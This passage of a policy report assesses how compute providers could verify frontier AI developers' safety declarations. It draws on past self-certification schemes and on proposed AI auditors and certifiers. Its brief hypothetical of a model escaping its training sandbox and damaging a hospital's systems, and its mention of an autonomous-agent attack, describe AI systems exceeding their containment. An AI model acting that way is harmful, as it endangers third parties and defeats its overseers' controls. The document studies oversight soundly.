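- The list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 were current members. The others had mostly let their certification lapse or were duplicates.
- Only 348 met basic requirements such as having a public privacy policy that mentioned Safe Harbor and named somebody independent to handle complaints.
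- Only 54 of those 348 applied their promise to all kinds of data.

Most of the failures took no judgement to identify, and anyone with a web browser could have found them. Some did depend on Galexia's judgement: it removed 107 members because they used arbitration services that it thought too expensive for ordinary consumers. The review had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether members treated data better than other companies did.

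Another 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members, many of them for years. Of these, 36 also held a private seal confirming the membership they lacked. The official list contradicted all 206 claims, which suggests that hardly anybody checked it. A compute provider should therefore check the register, even if the developer's paperwork looks convincing.

May (2009) reports in *FTC Challenges Privacy Safe Harbor Certification Claims* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases over such claims in October 2009, against six companies. Six is about 3% of the 206 that Galexia had found. The settlements prohibited the companies from misrepresenting their membership of any such programme again, according to Hunton's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions*. A company considering a false claim would have expected a small chance of detection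 and a penalty close to zero.

Companies continued to make false claims of membership after these cases. Galexia responded that more than 300 were still doing so, and four years later its director told a European Parliament committee that many claims of membership were false (EUobserver, *Hundreds of US companies make false data protection claims*). The FTC settled with twelve more companies in January 2014 (Kelley Drye, *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions*, 2014). The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance.

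#### Seals that attracted the wrong sites

Private companies also sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. The best known, TRUSTe, relied mainly on what each site reported about itself. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular websites that the security company SiteAdvisor had automatically tested for spyware, spam and similar problems.

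| | Sites tested | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

An untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely to carry the TRUSTe seal as a trustworthy one. Edelman calls this adverse selection, because untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from a seal that is easy to get. TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because the sites paid its fees. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine investigated applicants more closely and did not have this problem. About 1.0% of its certified sites were untrustworthy, but that was just three sites, and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant.

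TRUSTe objected to the use of SiteAdvisor's ratings, which tested for things that the seal never promised and, TRUSTe argued, sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four bad members Edelman named had never held a seal and was on the list because of a database error. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. These are reasonable concerns, but they don't explain why a stricter seal did better on the same test.

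Edelman's result concerns who chooses to make a declaration, so it matters less if a provider requires one from every large customer. Everybody would sign, so bad developers would not be over-represented among the signatories, but the signature would not help the provider tell developers apart either. His study also shows that careful checking can keep a scheme small. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates and closed to new applicants, apparently in part because so few sites had joined. A checker of frontier developers would have only a few dozen companies to examine, so a slow and thorough process is much more practical there than it was for the web.

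### Self-reporting with inspectors nearby

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Companies that use this policy also commit to monitoring their own compliance. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed a sample of American industrial facilities, all covered by the Clean Air Act, from 1993 to 2003 to find out when such commitments led to better compliance.

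Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. So self-regulation was most useful among companies that were already fairly willing to comply and expected an inspector anyway. Short and Toffel conclude that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

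Companies also seem to have been selective about which violations they reported under the policy. These were typically minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than excess emissions. A provider that invited developers to report their own lapses should expect many reports of late documents and few of escaped models, unless it had another way to learn about escapes.

The finding that facilities followed through less often when explicitly threatened complicates the case for attaching conditions to compute. A developer that signs a safety commitment only to keep its cluster is in a similar position. Close surveillance appeared to help where an explicit threat did not, which favours regular checks over an ultimatum at the start of a run.

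### Danish taxpayers and compute records

The clearest evidence about when people tell the truth on a form comes from a Danish tax experiment, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). Working with the researchers, the tax authority thoroughly audited half of a random sample of more than 40,000 people, whether or not their returns looked suspicious, and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

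Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the tax authority. Auditors found that people evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that somebody else had also reported, and on roughly 40% of the income that only they reported, such as self-employment earnings. Kleven and colleagues argue that most Danes were honest about their wages because they could not have got away with lying. Past audits and warning letters made people declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on the rest, where there was almost nothing to correct.

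A compute provider knows how many accelerators it supplied and for how many hours, just as an employer knows what it paid. A developer that knows the provider reports this usage directly to a regulator has little to gain by declaring 9 × 10^25 operations for a booking that could have performed three times as many. Denmark's experience suggests that such reporting could improve the accuracy of compute declarations more than any fine in the current state laws.

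The parallel between employers' wage reports and compute providers' records is weakened by two differences. An employer's report is close to the taxable amount, whereas a provider's record gives only an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run, and it covers only that provider's machines. Employers also have little reason to help their staff cheat on tax, and a large employer would need many people to keep quiet. A provider that owns part of a developer has more reason to help that developer misreport.

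Like self-employment income, most of the safety information a provider wants is known only to the party reporting it. Examples include how the developer's last model did on a test, how many alerts its staff ignored, and whether a manager overruled the safety team. The 40% figure should not be applied to AI companies, which differ from self-employed taxpayers, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be unusually candid about these matters. Kleven and colleagues' study does suggest that random audits could be a cheap improvement, since the prospect of an audit was enough to make people more truthful.

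### Security declarations by government suppliers

Self-declarations by American defence contractors cover almost the same subject that a compute provider would ask about. From the end of 2017, contractors holding sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements, and in practice they vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the defence department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. From late 2020 they had to assess themselves and give the department their score, on a scale from −203 to 110.

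The defence contractor MORSECORP submitted a cybersecurity self-assessment score of 104 to the US Department of Defense in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the record only in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit. The department had accepted the score for more than two years without noticing that it was wrong.

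The department has since decided that it needs outside checks. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) still lets companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves. At the next level, most companies need a certificate from an accredited assessor every three years, and a senior company official must affirm compliance every year in between. The department estimated that this level would include about 80,000 companies, only about 4,000 of which could assess themselves. A third level adds an assessment by the government.

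CMMC started with self-assessments on 10 November 2025. Under the published schedule, the second phase began a year later and generally requires the outside certificate for contracts at the middle level. Later phases extend the scheme to nearly all relevant contracts by November 2028. It is too early to know whether certified contractors suffer fewer thefts. The department chose certification because self-assessment had disappointed it, not because anyone had shown that certificates work.

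#### The software security form

In 2022 the White House told US federal agencies to collect a signed statement from each software supplier that it developed its software securely, for example by protecting the systems used to build it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the form in March 2024, for a chief executive or an authorised deputy to sign. Suppliers could submit an outside assessment instead.

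In January 2025 President Biden ordered the agency to verify a sample of the statements and report the results to the National Cyber Director, a White House official. He encouraged the director to refer any statements that failed verification to the Attorney General. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, before they could have had much effect. In January 2026 his budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement, describing the process as unproven and burdensome, though agencies may still use the form. Nobody appears to have measured whether signing it made any company's software safer, so the episode shows only how easily a requirement can lapse when nobody checks compliance.

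#### Paying people to report lies

The False Claims Act, the law used against MORSECORP, lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person who brings the case usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the recovery. The Act therefore increases both the penalty for a false declaration and the chance of being caught, since any employee with a copy of the real assessment has a financial reason to bring a case. In 2021 the Justice Department began deliberately using the Act against suppliers that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

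MORSECORP still overstated its score, so the threat of legal action did not deter every company. It is unknown how many other companies the threat kept honest, because truthful scores don't lead to court cases.

A developer's statement to a private compute provider would normally fall outside this law, because no federal money depends on it unless the developer also sells to the government and makes the same false claim there. The provider's contract could require the developer to pay a large sum for false statements, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, and the provider would have to be willing to sue its own customer. Lawmakers could create a similar reward for reporting false safety statements. That would probably do more than a larger fine, because employees hold most of the evidence.

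### Whether a signature makes people more honest

Some supporters of attestations hope that signing itself makes people behave more ethically. A famous 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, seemed to show this. It reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Two laboratory experiments supported the idea, as did a field experiment with a car insurer on some 13,000 policies. In the field experiment, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, even though this meant a higher premium.

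The same researchers and two colleagues later tried to repeat the result. In 2020 they reported six further experiments, with about 5,800 participants in all, in which the position of the signature made no difference. One of the six closely copied the first laboratory experiment with more than ten times as many people. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. For instance, the mileage figures were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, which no real group of drivers would produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

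Both papers mainly compared two places to sign, so they do not show that signing is useless. A larger experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on more than 21,000 British and American participants, who played a game in which they could cheat on a tax. About half of the oaths raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Oaths that spelled out the behaviour in question tended to do better.

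That is a modest effect on individuals playing for small sums. A company's attestation passes through lawyers and several managers, and the person who signs it may never have seen the evidence. A provider could reasonably make the text specific, since that is easy, but should expect the act of signing to have very little effect.

### What AI companies did with their voluntary commitments

AI developers have made public promises of this kind since July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights. Nine more companies joined by July 2024. No agency checked whether the companies complied.

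Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored the 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. The lowest average for any commitment, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the scores reflect disclosure, a company that guards its weights well without disclosing it would also score zero. Two years after the promise, most of the companies had given outsiders no way to tell whether they were protecting their weights.

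The second set of promises came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later 20, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By METR's count, 12 had done so by March 2025, and still 12 by December. xAI published a draft in time for Paris, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August.

About 60% of the signatories did something that anybody could check, but the frameworks they published were weak. Stelling and colleagues (2025), from the research group SaferAI and elsewhere, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting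 the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. The criteria are demanding, and people who doubt that AI risks can be quantified would give the frameworks higher scores.

Companies and outsiders also disagreed about whether the promises were being kept. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right. Some of these promises have since become legal duties for the largest developers under laws such as SB 53, and others have been dropped, including Anthropic's pledge to pause.

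These studies have no comparison group, so they cannot show that the commitments changed anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before Seoul. Several other companies published their first in the weeks around the Paris deadline, which is decent evidence that a public promise with a date can lead a company to publish a framework, but not that the framework changed a training run.

### What separated the regimes that worked

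In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that members of effective programmes face real pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that an impartial evaluator, often a third party, assesses them clearly. He contrasts Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the Institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered one shutdown.

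The cases above suggest adding two conditions. Declarations are most accurate when the person declaring knows that somebody else holds the same facts, as in Denmark. Companies do more of what they promise when failure would hurt them directly, which may explain why Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. A heavy penalty is a poor substitute for these conditions, since the False Claims Act did not stop MORSECORP.

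| Regime | What happened | How far AI training resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Danish income that others also report | Almost no evasion | Closely for total computing power, because the provider has its own record |
| Danish income that only the taxpayer reports | Widespread evasion | Closely for tests, alerts and internal decisions, though companies may behave differently from individuals |
| Clean Air Act commitments | Kept more often under close inspection | Weakly, since no American inspector regularly visits training runs |
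| Nuclear companies' mutual inspections | Apparently effective | Partly: there are few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator clearly has the power to stop a run on safety grounds |
| Responsible Care before certification | No visible benefit for pollution | Closely: companies share a reputation and sign for themselves. Chemical plants at least reported emissions that researchers could study |
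| Safe Harbor | Hundreds of false claims | Closely, if a register exists and providers do not consult it |
| TRUSTe seals | Worse sites held more seals | Partly: a required attestation avoids the selection problem, but a lax checker would still be a problem |
| Defence contractors' own scores | At least some badly wrong | Very closely in subject, though whistleblowers would have no reward |

On this evidence, a provider can give substantial weight to statements that it checks against its own records or a public register. It should give much less weight to a statement about testing or conduct from a developer that expects no inspection. Such a statement may still prompt a careful company to check its work more closely, and it gives a whistleblower a specific claim to contradict. But the statements that matter most come from developers with poor records, and Short and Toffel found that companies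 with poor records were the least likely to keep their commitments.

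## Third-party certifiers between providers and developers

A developer has more reason to describe its tests and conduct honestly if it expects an inspection. Compute providers are badly placed to inspect developers, so a third-party certifier could examine the developer against a standard and report the result.

### How the arrangement would work

The provider's contract would name the standard the developer must meet and the certifiers the provider accepts. The certifier would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the developer's records, interview staff and rerun some of the developer's tests, perhaps without taking any papers off the premises. It would give the developer a full report and the provider only a short certificate, which the provider would confirm with the certifier is genuine.

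If a third party certifies the developer, the provider doesn't need staff who can judge a sandbox or a biology test, and the developer doesn't have to reveal its secrets to a provider that competes with it. Several providers can also rely on the same certificate. If ten developers each rent from four providers, this takes ten examinations, compared with 40 if every provider examines all its customers. A provider that has to accept any valid certificate also has one less excuse for delaying a rival's run.

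If eight specialists spent three months at a developer and each cost $40,000 a month, the certifier's fee would be about $1 million, or a quarter of one per cent of the $390 million rent for the 90-day run in earlier examples. But if 100,000 accelerators stood idle until the certifier finished, the developer would lose more than four times that fee every day, so the certifier should do most of its work before the provider delivers the machines.

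The certifier is also one more party that could leak secrets or make mistakes. A certifier that examines five frontier developers holds sensitive information about all of them, which makes it an attractive target for spies. Its carelessness would also mislead every provider that relies on it, whereas a careless provider misjudges only its own customers.

### Laws and plans for certifiers

As of December 2026, no established scheme certifies a frontier training run before it starts. The table compares the schemes and proposals that come closest.

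| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Who accredits the examiner | Who pays | Result before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | The risks of an AI system or model in operation | A state agency, under criteria due by 2028 | Probably the company examined | Unlikely |
| California, AB 1405 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Nobody; the state only registers auditors, from 2029 | Probably the company examined | Only if another law requires an audit that early |
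| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether a large developer complies with the Act and its own safety framework | Nobody | The developer | Yes, but about the company, and up to a year old |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls work during training and deployment | Nobody | Probably the company | Possibly, from 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Nobody | Depends on the agreement | Yes, if the developer shares its plans |
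| Hassabis's standards body | Dangerous abilities of finished models | The body would do the testing itself, with government backing | AI companies | No |
| Brundage and colleagues' levels | More at each level | Nobody yet | Depends on the scheme | Possible |

#### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their qualifications and methods and explain how they manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a false statement or a lapse in cybersecurity. A designated organisation may charge the company it examines a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on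 the result.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A compute provider could still use the designation to identify competent certifiers, which it would struggle to do alone. However, the minimum criteria concern an AI system or model "in operation", so an organisation could earn the designation without ever having examined a training plan.

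Under the other law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so an audit required only by a provider's contract might fall outside it.

Some of AB 1405's rules are worth copying into such a contract anyway. An auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in evidence or access. Auditors may not examine their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead. Registration is weak evidence of competence, because auditors supply most of the information about themselves and the state must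 publish a statement that it does not endorse them.

#### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to be audited. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the review to take place at its offices and may restrict note-taking. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings.

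The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Compute providers could therefore ask for an Illinois report without setting up anything new. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

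The reports will have weaknesses as evidence for a training run. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little conduct to examine under the Act. A start-up with no revenue that trains a very large first model will have no report.

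#### The auditor clause in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a one-page accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should work during training as well as deployment, so the auditor would examine controls that matter to a compute provider. The auditor requirement also covers Google, Meta and xAI, which have their own data centres that no outside provider checks.

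The accord is voluntary. It sets no detailed standard for the auditor's tests and creates no penalties or certification process, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. Each company can choose its own auditor, who needs no licence. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, counts this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing, and adds that the FTC could act against a company that breaks a public promise.

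CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. Their auditors could produce findings before some of next year's training runs, but the accord does not appear to require the companies to share those findings outside the company. A provider would have to ask for them by contract.

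#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for outside evaluators to have permanent access to frontier developers to verify their safety measures. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it. An evaluator present all year could examine the sandbox before a run, watch how staff respond to alerts, and notice when a plan changes. Of the schemes in the table, this one best fits the timing of a training run.

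Evaluators with that access depend on the developer, which can narrow it or end it when the agreement runs out. People who work beside a safety team for a year may also come to share its assumptions. Developers could rotate the evaluators, as many countries require for lead audit partners, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports Elon Musk's suggestion that competing companies test one another's models. Competitors would have the expertise but would not provide the confidentiality that makes a certifier useful.

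#### A self-regulator for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and independent experts would hold most seats on its board. TechCentral reports that developers would at first volunteer models for review up to 30 days before release, and that passing could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that the body could slow the industry down if needed. Tests of a finished model come too late to help a compute provider decide whether to host that model's training run, but the results would be useful when deciding about the next one.

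Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that such a body can work without penalties. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion," he said, according to TechCentral. FINRA has power because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join and because a government agency supervises it. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block unsafe models.

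The standards body now being developed is less like FINRA than Hassabis's version. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that it would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body would set standards for testing models and certify outside auditors, though Stan could not independently confirm the plan. The body does not appear to have launched.

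Such a body could accredit certifiers for compute providers sooner than California will, but three of the developers that most need examining would then decide who is qualified to examine them. Providers should be wary of relying on it unless people from outside the three companies control its board and funding.

#### Graded levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the four levels of assurance described earlier, a scale that any of the bodies above could adopt. They suggested the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The scale would help a provider tell a certificate based on a three-week visit from one based on a six-month investigation.

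### Whether certifiers tell the truth

In most of these schemes, the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner. The best evidence on that practice comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator at 473 factories.

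About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians also returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from chimneys), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

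Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Similar changes may also work less well for AI. A technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two experts who examine the same safety case may honestly disagree. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish polluters, which gave factories a reason to respond to an accurate report.

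Even so, the result raises a concern about the new American laws. SB 813 and the Illinois Act forbid fees that depend on the findings, but a developer that dislikes its report can hire another certifier the following year. A certifier with five customers of equal size would then lose a fifth of its income. The Gujarat design would remove this pressure to please developers. Developers would pay into a pool, a regulator would choose each certifier at random from a list of qualified ones, and a second team would repeat part of the work. Even with only four qualified certifiers, a developer could not choose the most lenient.

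#### A certified product that was dangerous

Honest certifiers can also fail. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system, which allowed the company to put Europe's CE mark on the implants. TÜV announced its regular visits in advance, and the company's staff hid the evidence. By the time French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

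TÜV maintained that the company had deceived it and that its job was to examine the quality system, not the implants. Its work resembled an audit at one of Brundage and colleagues' lower levels, which do not aim to catch a company that hides evidence. An AI developer given two weeks' notice could also clean up its alert logs or tell staff what to leave out. A certifier of training runs should therefore be able to arrive unannounced and copy logs directly from the system that records them.

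#### The 2026 allegations about SOC 2 reports

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of supplying customers with ready-made evidence for security reports such as SOC 2. The writer alleged that auditors then approved nearly identical reports with little checking. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. The allegations concern Delve's customers rather than SOC 2 in general, and they do not prove fraud.

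A provider cannot settle such a dispute, but it can protect itself with a few simple checks. It can look up the accounting firm's licence and its latest peer review, in which other accountants inspect the firm's work, usually every three years. It can also ask the firm whether it issued the report, how many people worked on it and for how long. If two companies with very different systems submit reports with the same wording, the provider should call the auditor.

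### Who is liable when a certified run goes wrong

Suppose a certifier approves a developer's sandbox, but a model escapes it during training and damages a hospital's computers. The hospital would most likely sue the developer. The certificate does not transfer the developer's responsibility, though the developer could cite it as evidence of having taken care.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill in which certification created a legal presumption that could protect a developer in a civil case. The final law makes an audit relevant to such a case but not conclusive. That seems the better rule, because a developer whose certificate protected it from lawsuits would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. As Cato argues, an audit can still help a court decide whether a company was reckless or had an accident that good practice would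 not have prevented.

The extent of developers' own liability is uncertain. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, brought partly under California's law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a federal task force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable.

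#### The certifier's liability

The developer can sue the certifier for breach of contract if the work was careless, but these contracts often limit damages to a small multiple of the fee. If the fee were $1 million and the limit three times that, the certifier would owe at most $3 million for an accident that might cost $3 billion.

A compute provider has no contract with the certifier unless it arranges one, so it may be unable to sue over a careless certification. American courts have dealt with the same problem in cases about accountants, and the rules vary by state. In New York, an outsider can usually sue a careless accountant only if the accountant knew that this particular outsider would rely on the report and showed that knowledge in its dealings with the outsider. California allows some claims by people the accountant specifically intended to influence. Judges might treat AI certifiers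 the same way, so a provider should insist on a certificate that names it as entitled to rely on the result.

The implant cases show how uncertain a certifier's liability can be. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to inspect the implants or make unannounced visits, but had to act on evidence that a product might break the rules. It left damages to national law. Germany's federal court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV, while a Paris appeal court held TÜV negligent in 2021.

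#### The provider's protection

Even without checking a certificate, a provider that only rents out machines would often have a good defence against the hospital, since American law rarely holds one company liable for what another does. Checking a certificate would strengthen that defence but not guarantee success. SB 813's rule about audits applies when the defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system allegedly caused harm, and renting machines to a developer may not count.

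The protection is weakest when the provider knows something the certifier did not. If the provider's network logs show traffic leaving a cluster certified as isolated, it can hardly claim to have relied on the certificate. A provider could also increase its legal risk by checking certificates carelessly. Courts sometimes hold that a company that takes on a safety task for others' benefit must perform it with reasonable care. A provider that advertised its certificate checks and then ignored a withdrawal notice might face a claim that a provider with no checks would avoid.

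Lawyers may therefore advise providers not to ask. A legislature could remove that reason by protecting providers from liability if they confirm that a certificate is valid, act promptly if it is withdrawn and know of no problem. Until then, a provider's contract should require the developer to cover the provider's losses from a run. That promise is worth less from a start-up that could go bankrupt than from Google.

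### Objections to certifiers

**Too few people can do the work.** Testing a frontier model or its sandbox takes skills that developers pay heavily for, and specialists move between developers and assessors. Singer and colleagues' report, which recommends a stronger assessment system in California, lists 18 writers and advisers, one of whom now works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. Illinois delayed its audit requirement until 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

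Certification would require a fairly small workforce. If 12 developers each had a yearly examination by eight people for three months, and together started 40 covered runs a year that each needed three people for a month, the work would total 408 person-months, or 34 people working full-time. Finding enough people with the right skills would still be hard, particularly on a certifier's salaries, and several would have conflicts of interest. But the group is small enough that a modest levy on large training runs could pay them well.

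**There is no agreed standard for AI audits.** The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature for this reason. Its witness told legislators that registering AI auditors without objective standards would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. A supporter replied that businesses could not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI.

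The Chamber is right that no certifier could now certify a training run as safe, because there is no agreed definition of safety. But a certifier can already check narrower claims that don't need one, such as whether a model can reach the internet from its sandbox or whether a run stops when nobody answers an alert. SB 813's working groups, which must include engineers from competing companies as well as safety experts, could add more such claims. A provider would do better to start with a short list of testable claims than to wait for a complete standard.

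**Certification favours the largest developers.** FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the leading companies' requests for safety rules and antitrust exemptions as possible "moat digging", according to Fladgate. *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on the AI Central blog, argues that if lawmakers turned the White House accord into law, smaller rivals would have to build the teams and committees it describes, which its signatories would already have.

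The fee alone is weak support for this objection. A $1 million examination is about 1.4% of the cost of a $70 million run, against 0.25% for the larger run in the earlier example, and the difference would disappear if developers paid into the pool in proportion to their computing power. Smaller companies may be hurt more by delay than by the fee, and also by standards that assume a large company's structure, such as one with a separate internal team to check each control. Who writes the standard therefore matters more than the price, and Ferguson's suspicion would have some force if three of the largest developers wrote it.

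### What the certificate should contain

The example below continues the case of the fictional developer that starts training in June 2027.

| Item | What the certificate might state |
|---|---|
| Scope | "We examined the training cluster, its sandbox as configured on 20 May 2027, and compliance with version 4 of the safety framework. We did not examine staff vetting or machines at other providers." |
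| Level | "We worked at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels and assumed that nobody was deliberately deceiving us." |
| Date | "We gathered evidence between 1 March and 25 May 2027." |
| Exceptions | "We found three minor exceptions. The developer has corrected two." |
| Expiry | "This certificate ends on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the run passes 3 × 10^26 operations or a new service connects to the cluster." |
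| Payment | "The developer paid a flat fee into a pool. The regulator chose us by lot." |
| Reliance | "The providers named below may rely on this certificate." |
| Withdrawal | "We will tell each of those providers within 24 hours if we suspend or withdraw it." |

The certificate discloses almost nothing about how the developer trains its models. The provider can see from the line on scope that nobody has examined the machines it does not own. The expiry conditions are more useful than a date alone, because the provider can check the number of operations against its billing records.

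Withdrawing a certificate is the hardest part to get right. A certifier that finds a serious problem after certification needs the developer's advance consent to tell the provider, or it could face a lawsuit for breaking confidentiality. The notice need only give the category of problem, such as a containment failure, refused access or an overdue document, so that the provider knows which response in its contract to use. If the developer stops cooperating, the certifier should suspend the certificate for that reason alone.

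The provider should also be able to look up a certificate's current status at any time, because emails can go missing and a developer might present a certificate that has already lapsed. The international association of accreditation bodies already runs an online database where users can check certificates for standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. A certifier may also lose its accreditation during a run. Stopping its customers' training immediately would punish developers for the certifier's failure, so the contract could give each of them 60 days to obtain a certificate from another body, unless the provider sees signs of immediate danger.
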